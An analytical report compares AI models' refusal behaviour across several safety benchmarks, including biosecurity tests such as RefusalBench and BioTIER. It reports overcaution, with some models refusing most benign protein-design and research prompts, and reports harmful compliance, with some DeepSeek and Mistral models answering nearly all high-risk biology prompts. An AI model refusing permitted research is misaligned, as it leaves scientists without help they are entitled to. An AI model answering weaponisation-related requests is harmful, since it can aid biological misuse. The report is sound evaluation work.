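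### The model called DeepSeek-R1-7B

The most permissive model in the audit has 7 billion parameters, while the full R1 that DeepSeek offers in its app has 671 billion. The smaller one is a distilled model, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 sample answers produced with R1. Al Hasan and Biswas label the 32B model, also a retrained Qwen, "Distill" but do not say what the 7B model was built on.

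The audit therefore provides no direct evidence about R1 or V3, and its description of DeepSeek as a permissive "ecosystem" is based on two models built on Qwen. Its results are still relevant to people who run small models at home, since they are far more likely to download a distilled version than the full R1.

DeepSeek-R1-32B, a distilled model, shares a base model with Qwen-2.5-32B, so the large gap in harmful answers between them must come from later training. The DeepSeek version refused about 33 fewer harmless prompts out of 80,359 and gave about 103 more harmful answers out of 655. DeepSeek's distilled models probably never learned to refuse, rather than losing Qwen's refusals during distillation, because DeepSeek started from versions that Alibaba had not yet trained as chat assistants.

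An experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, supports this explanation. They trained five base models on 12,000 reasoning examples written by R1. The resulting Qwen-2.5-7B almost never gave an outright refusal to OR-Bench's hard but harmless prompts, but it handled only 32% of AdvBench's harmful requests safely. When they repeated the training with 1,300 added examples of reasoning about safe and unsafe readings of a request, the new model handled every AdvBench request safely and still refused almost none of the harmless prompts.

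That result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues count a careful partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that hedged on everything would score perfectly. Still, the original model evidently didn't need to comply with harmful requests in order to be helpful.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform with over 40 safety and security tests, also compared Qwen models with versions distilled from R1. The distilled 7B model scored 75 out of 100 for safety, against 90 for Alibaba's chat version, but scored higher for avoiding false refusals (90 against 83). At 14B, the distilled model scored lower on both, so distillation can raise harmful compliance without reducing false refusals.

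### How much the judge matters

The false refusal rates from Al Hasan and Biswas's two judges had a correlation of 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 0.11% with the Llama judge and 1.12% with the Qwen judge. The judges differed mainly on replies that helped indirectly or added a disclaimer.

A tenfold difference between two tiny rates makes the order of the safest models unreliable. It also weakens the audit's main finding, because errors in measuring harm tend to push a correlation towards zero even if a real relation exists. It would not change the choice between Qwen-2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, whose rates on OR-Bench are much further apart, at 0.16% and 29.71%.

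To check which judge was right, one of the researchers read 50 XSTest replies on which the judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These numbers can't both be right, because the judges labeled each reply differently and the two counts should therefore total at most 50. The audit's appendix also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which contradicts the existence of these disagreements.

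### Whether families keep their character

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models from one family behave alike across generations, and that one version is therefore a reasonable guide to the others. On ToxiGen, three generations of small Qwen models each refused about 3% of harmless prompts. The Llama models refused more, though the difference between families was not statistically significant. But the Llama rates varied widely between generations, rising from 6.6% for Llama 2 to 17.1% for Llama 3, then falling to 8.6% for Llama 3.1.

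The OR-Bench results show that caution can change sharply between versions of the same model family. At 70 billion parameters, Llama's refusals of hard harmless prompts fell from 96% in version 2 to 38% in version 3 and 3% in version 3.1, while the share of toxic prompts it accepted rose from 0.3% to 21% and then 30%. In about a year, Llama went from one of the most cautious families to one of the most permissive. Gemini became more cautious, refusing 10% of the hard harmless prompts in version 1.0 Pro and 88% in 1.5 Pro.

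Qwen's good record doesn't hold for every version or test. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on complied with 38% of requests in harmful categories, the highest rate of any model tested. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, at 8%. The categories include specialised advice, where compliance may be reasonable, so not all of that 38% is harmful. But even Qwen2.5-7B, which answered almost none of OR-Bench's toxic prompts harmfully, answered 13% to 25% of the blunter requests in Kim and Kim's tests. Buyers should check the specific version rather than rely on the family's reputation.

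### Harder harmless questions

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes older tests of false refusals as close to saturated, so they may understate the benefit of a low-refusal model. Zhang and colleagues built FalseReject to be harder. One model writes prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, another checks for any that are truly unsafe, and a prompt is kept only if at least one of four test models refuses it. Human annotators then checked the roughly 1,100 test prompts.

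The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model refused on three tests.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, random sample | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.6% | 23.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2% | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.2% | 5.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.8% | 2.7% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7.2% | 0.7% | 18.3% |

Mistral's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet grows from 6 percentage points on XSTest to 40 on FalseReject. The larger lead matters for people whose work involves many borderline questions, such as crime novelists or security staff. Mistral's lead over Qwen is under 5 points even on FalseReject.

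In the main comparison of 29 models, R1 complied fully with 87.53% of the prompts, more than any other model. An earlier version of Mistral 7B complied fully with 82.14%. Nearly all their other replies were careful partial answers, and each model refused outright less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, complied far less often than R1, so reasoning alone doesn't explain R1's high compliance rate.

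The FalseReject comparison includes no harmful prompts, so a model that answered everything would rank first. Full compliance isn't always the best reply, though. The annotators kept prompts that a model could answer safely given enough context, and Zhang and colleagues criticise a model that answers such a prompt without considering the risk.

### Grok, ChatGPT and DeepSeek in aiXamine

Deniz and colleagues measured both errors, and their results don't fit the reputations of the low-refusal models. Higher scores are better in both columns.

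| Model | Avoiding false refusals | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 94.43 | 91.19 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 94.39 | 96.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.33 | 96.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.41 | 93.26 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.57 | 96.88 |
| Ministral 8B | 68.29 | 84.86 |
| Fanar 7B | 60.09 | 97.89 |

Fanar, an Arabic-focused model from Qatar, is a typical overcautious model. Ministral, one of Mistral's small models, did badly on both false refusals and harmful compliance. Across the 16 models with both scores, the correlation between the two errors is about −0.16, much closer to the 2026 audit's result than to OR-Bench's.

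DeepSeek's chat model looks surprisingly cautious, but its first score is hard to interpret. The score averages four tests, including XSTest, which penalizes models for answering unsafe questions as well as for refusing safe ones. DeepSeek scored only 68 on XSTest, so some of the apparent overcaution may be a willingness to answer unsafe questions. It answered 94% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, slightly more than ChatGPT-4o, but only 81% and 83% on two easier sets of harmless prompts. Deniz and colleagues do not explain why it did worse on the easier sets.

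The XSTest questions also obscure a difference between Grok 3 and ChatGPT-4o, whose scores for avoiding false refusals are practically equal. On the three tests with only harmless prompts, Grok answered about 98% and ChatGPT about 96%, but Grok lost this lead on XSTest. Since it refused so few harmless prompts elsewhere, it probably lost most of its XSTest points by answering unsafe questions, perhaps a third of those in the test. Grok's safety score was nearly 6 points lower than ChatGPT's. The gap was widest on a set of harmful questions covering many topics, where 14% of Grok's answers were unsafe, compared with 1.5% of ChatGPT's.

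## RefusalBench: biological research questions put to 19 models

General audits contain few specialist questions, so they are a poor guide to how models will respond when a biologist needs help with a virus or a toxin. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025), an early test of refusals in science, gave four models 512 prompts, 86% of them about controlled substances and the rest about industrial chemicals and plastic recycling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the prompts, Grok-2 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 10% and Mistral's model none.

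The prompts ranged from the industrial uses of steroids, which only Grok-2 declined to discuss, to the synthesis of a designer drug, which only Mistral's model agreed to outline. Noever and McKee did not mark which prompts deserved a refusal. Claude's 73% refusal rate therefore includes both correct and false refusals, and Mistral's model, which refused nothing, gave harmful answers as well as useful ones.

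Weidener and colleagues tried to separate the two in RefusalBench, which they ran in May 2026. They asked each model to do the same task on harmless and dangerous targets.

### How RefusalBench works

The main test has 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group share a task but have different targets. In one group, the model has to plan the design of a binder, a protein that attaches to another protein. The benign version targets a human protein, the borderline version a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*.

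Each target's category is based on public databases and official lists. Benign targets are human proteins with no biosecurity warnings. Borderline targets come from organisms that laboratories handle at the second-highest level of containment, or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. Dual-use targets are either toxins or from organisms that require the highest level of containment or are controlled by the US government as "select agents". Weidener and colleagues checked that the three kinds of prompt did not differ in length or technical vocabulary, so a model that refuses only the dual-use version is probably reacting to the target.

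Each of the 19 models responded to every prompt five times, which gives about 235 replies per category. The system prompt told the model to be a helpful computational biology research assistant and to answer as completely as possible, and it did not mention safety. Three judge models, from Nvidia, Cohere and AI21, labelled the replies by majority vote. Deflections counted as refusals, but partial answers with caveats did not.

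A separate set of 15 prompts tests whether a model refuses when it clearly should. These prompts involve the same kinds of dangerous target, but they ask for a procedure to optimise something harmful and give no defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose. Each model receives each prompt five times, for a total of 75 replies. Weidener and colleagues expect a well-trained model to refuse at least 95% of the time, and they keep the wording of the prompts secret.

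### Both ends of the scale

Overall refusal rates on the main test ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table shows ten of the 19 models.

| Model | Should-refuse replies refused, of 75 | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 75 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72 | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
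| Nemotron 3 Super | 67 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7 each refused in all 75 of their replies to questions that should be refused, but Grok refused in only about seven of its 235 replies to benign questions, and Opus in about 180. Grok also did better on these two measures than GPT-5.5, Kimi and the other Claude models. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 almost never refused either kind of question.

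Answering dangerous prompts gave Mistral no advantage on benign ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super refused equally few benign prompts, but it also refused in 67 of its 75 replies to prompts that should be refused. Grok 4.20, Nemotron 3 Super and Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite form the frontier on these two measures, meaning that no other model did better on one without doing worse on the other. Gemini refused no benign prompts, but it refused in only 45% of its replies to the prompts it should have refused. No model from Mistral or DeepSeek is on the frontier.

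Grok recognised the dangerous prompts while refusing few harmless ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came close on both counts. Kimi refused nearly everything, so its refusal of the dangerous prompts is little evidence that it recognised them.

Refusals are also hard to explain by country. Kimi and DeepSeek both come from China, but on the main test Kimi refused nearly everything and DeepSeek's models almost nothing. Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference between American and Asian models on benign prompts, although a comparison of 17 models could easily have missed a moderate one. Mistral's was the only European model, so the test can't show how European models behave in general.

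False refusals are especially disruptive in this field because biologists have begun to use language models to run a series of design programs, and one refusal can stop the whole series. If a project needed five benign steps and refusals were independent, Grok would finish 86% of projects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 14%, and Claude Opus 4.7 fewer than one in a thousand. Refusals of related requests are probably correlated, so the true completion rates would be higher, but the models would rank in the same order.

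Refusals also varied by type of task. When the targets were human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that Anthropic's safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the output. How usable the output is makes sense as a consideration, but it is a poor reason to block enzyme design on harmless human proteins.

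Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about a third of benign prompts, while Opus 4.7 refused over three quarters. Opus 4.7 mostly refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, 21 of them benign, and no prompt changed in the other direction. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression because the older versions already refused every dual-use and should-refuse prompt. For the same reason, the test could not show any improvement in how Opus 4.7 handles harmful requests. Opus 4.7 may have become better at stopping jailbreaks, which RefusalBench does not include.

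Anthropic has since reversed part of the change. Opus 4.8 has a benign refusal rate of 57% on Weidener and colleagues' online leaderboard, though they had replaced two of the three judge models by then.

### Which prompts should a model refuse?

The paper calculates Youden's J, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones, in two ways. Both treat the benign prompts as harmless. When the should-refuse prompts count as harmful, Grok scores 1.000 − 0.030 = 0.970. When the dual-use prompts do instead, it scores 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. Grok has the highest score of the 19 models either way.

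Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version in their paper because it compares requests for the same work. The should-refuse prompts are openly harmful, so a model might recognise them by their wording alone. But a model can also refuse dual-use prompts more often than openly harmful ones. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of the dual-use prompts but only 11% of the should-refuse prompts. The online leaderboard, however, ranks models by the should-refuse version.

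Refusing the dual-use version may be the wrong response. A binder for a bacterial toxin could be the start of an antidote, and Weidener and colleagues deliberately kept a legitimate research context in these prompts. They acknowledge that nobody has established which borderline and dual-use prompts a model should refuse. Establishing this would require independent experts to read each prompt.

A model's dual-use score on RefusalBench rises if it refuses to design a binder for a staphylococcal toxin, but another biology benchmark treats a very similar request as ordinary research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), LatchBio's test of disguised hazards, includes a routine task that asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, because researchers do similar work to develop antivenom. A model would lose credit for refusing this task.

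The last column of this table therefore gives J calculated a third way, assuming that all 141 main prompts deserve an answer and only the 15 others deserve a refusal. This calculation uses each model's overall refusal rate on the main test.

| Model | Should-refuse against benign | Dual-use against benign | Should-refuse against all 141 main prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.970 | 0.787 | 0.537 |
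| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.922 | 0.132 | 0.882 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.091 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

On this assumption Gemini does much better than Grok, which refused over half of the borderline prompts. Someone who thinks a public chatbot should stay away from select agents will prefer Grok, but a developer of tuberculosis treatments may well prefer Gemini. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral both score low in all three columns, Claude because it refused so many benign prompts and Mistral because it refused almost nothing.

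Gemini was also considerably more cautious on dual-use prompts than its low refusal rate suggests. It fully answered only 16% of them and partially answered 64%, with explicit caveats or omissions. DeepSeek R1 refused none but gave partial answers to 36%. A partial answer may leave out the dangerous step, or it may supply nearly everything and add a warning. Weidener and colleagues did not assess which of these happened, so the figures don't measure how much dangerous help either model gave.

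R1 hardly refused at all on the dual-use version. Its J of −0.004 comes from a single refusal of a harmless prompt among hundreds of replies, so it doesn't show that R1 refuses harmless prompts more readily than dangerous ones.

### Claude's refusals came largely from a filter

Every Claude refusal of a should-refuse prompt came from a content filter. Filters also produced most of the Claude models' refusals in a follow-up experiment with different system prompts. RefusalBench therefore measures Anthropic's service, and the same weights might behave quite differently without the filter.

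Weidener and colleagues also report that 99.8% of Claude's 2,223 refusals in the main test cite safety policy, and suggest that a few standard templates were responsible. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because their scoring procedure automatically labels blocked replies as citing safety policy.

Results for other companies' services make the filter explanation more convincing. In the LatchBio test, Wintermute and colleagues separated filter blocks from the model's own refusals, and found that OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks while the model refused only 4%. Weidener and colleagues give no such breakdown for Grok 4.20. xAI trained it to reason about its refusal policy before replying, which could help it distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, but xAI's service has filters too. Grok's lead over Claude therefore doesn't prove that xAI's refusal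 training is better than Anthropic's.

If a filter is responsible for most of Claude's false refusals, Anthropic could probably reduce them without retraining the model.

### How the system prompt changed the results

Weidener and colleagues tested how much their system prompt mattered by repeating 36 of the prompts on five models with four alternatives: no system prompt, a description of the model as a senior researcher with professional judgement, a description of the user as a credentialed researcher, and an instruction to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop a harmful biological agent and to refuse when in doubt. The table shows the share of the 36 prompts refused, averaged over five trials.

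| Model | Original prompt | No system prompt | Model as senior researcher | User as credentialed researcher | Told to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |

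The Claude models barely changed, as expected if a filter blocks requests regardless of the system prompt. Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts rose from 42% to 62% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work.

Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 can evidently refuse about a third of these prompts if an operator asks them to. This gives some support to Mistral's policy of letting customers set the limits. But the prompts were split equally among benign, borderline and dual-use, and the published results don't show which ones Mistral refused. It could have refused nearly all the dual-use prompts or an even mixture of the three kinds.

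The instruction took Amazon's model from refusing almost none of the prompts to refusing 86.7% of them. Borderline and dual-use prompts make up only two thirds of the set, so the model must have refused at least 60% of the benign ones. General safety instructions also raised false refusals in Mistral's early tests and in OR-Bench.

Grok 4.20 was not among the five models. Its score of 0.970 was measured under one system prompt, and xAI's own audit found that this version is unusually likely to follow system prompts that encourage misuse. A laboratory that writes its own system prompt should test Grok's refusals again with that prompt.

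### How firm the ranking is

Fifteen should-refuse prompts are too few to show that a model is safe. Weidener and colleagues base their margin of error on 75 replies, five to each prompt, which puts Grok's true refusal rate at 95% or higher. But asking the same question five times tells us much less than asking five different questions. If Grok would answer 18% of prompts like these, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of refusing all 15. Weidener and colleagues also wrote the prompts from only eight templates, so the prompts vary even less than their number suggests.

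A program labelled these replies by searching for refusal phrases, and it counted empty replies as refusals. Weidener and colleagues compared its labels with the judge models' on 150 replies from the main test, and the two agreed on 97%. All of the program's errors were missed refusals, so Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 may have refused slightly more often than once in 75, but errors of this size couldn't close the gap with Grok.

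The researchers' employer, Applied Scientific Intelligence, works on AI for biological research, so it has an interest in models that refuse less. The paper presents refusals mainly as interruptions to legitimate work. However, the main prompts, code and results are public, so critics can rerun the test or relabel the dual-use prompts. They would need access to the 15 secret prompts to do the same with those.

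### An independent check

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a larger test two months later. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 542 prompts written by biologists to 52 models, ten times each. They want models to refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144. They would let verified researchers ask 149 of the 398, which are dual-use questions such as how to isolate a virus from bat droppings. They tested the models between April and July 2026 and retested four of them on 2 July.

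| Model | High-risk refused, first test | High-risk refused, 2 July | Harmless answered, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | not retested | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| Three Mistral models | 9.1–10.2% | not retested | 98–100% |
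| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.6% | not retested | 98–100% |

The low-refusal models did badly again: Mistral's models answered about nine in ten of the high-risk prompts, and DeepSeek V3.1 answered more of them than any other model. The two tests gave similar results on this even though one came from SecureBio, which might be expected to favour more refusals, and the other from a company that uses AI for biology, which might be expected to favour fewer.

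Grok's lead is less secure. On the first test its J was between 0.76 and 0.78, slightly above Claude Opus 4.7 (0.74) but below Opus 4.8 (at least 0.81). By July Grok's score had fallen to around 0.65 and Gemini had overtaken it. Gemini's score rose because Google began blocking requests in its API, while the model still answered nearly all the harmless prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* therefore argues that fewer harmful answers and fewer false refusals are "not a one-for-one trade".

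Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the harmless prompts in SecureBio's test and 77% of the benign ones in RefusalBench. The RefusalBench rate is probably higher because its prompts ask for practical design work, while SecureBio's harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual. Marshall and colleagues found that the prompts Claude wrongly refused were mainly questions close to dangerous subjects, such as virology and biosafety. A student with a textbook question will therefore be refused far less often than a researcher designing proteins.

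Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain because it refused over 90% of the prompts in every RefusalBench category, but fewer than 30% of SecureBio's high-risk prompts and at most about 2% of the harmless ones. A model that won't design a binder for a human protein should surely refuse questions about weaponising a pathogen. A difference in the hosting service or its filters seems the most plausible cause, but neither group of researchers identifies one.

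Marshall and colleagues also counted how many questions someone could get answered by choosing a suitable model for each one. DeepSeek V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts most of the time, and adding the other 51 models raised the total only to 388. Someone with access to DeepSeek therefore has little need to get past Claude's filter, unless DeepSeek's answers are wrong or too vague to use. The test did not measure the quality of the answers.
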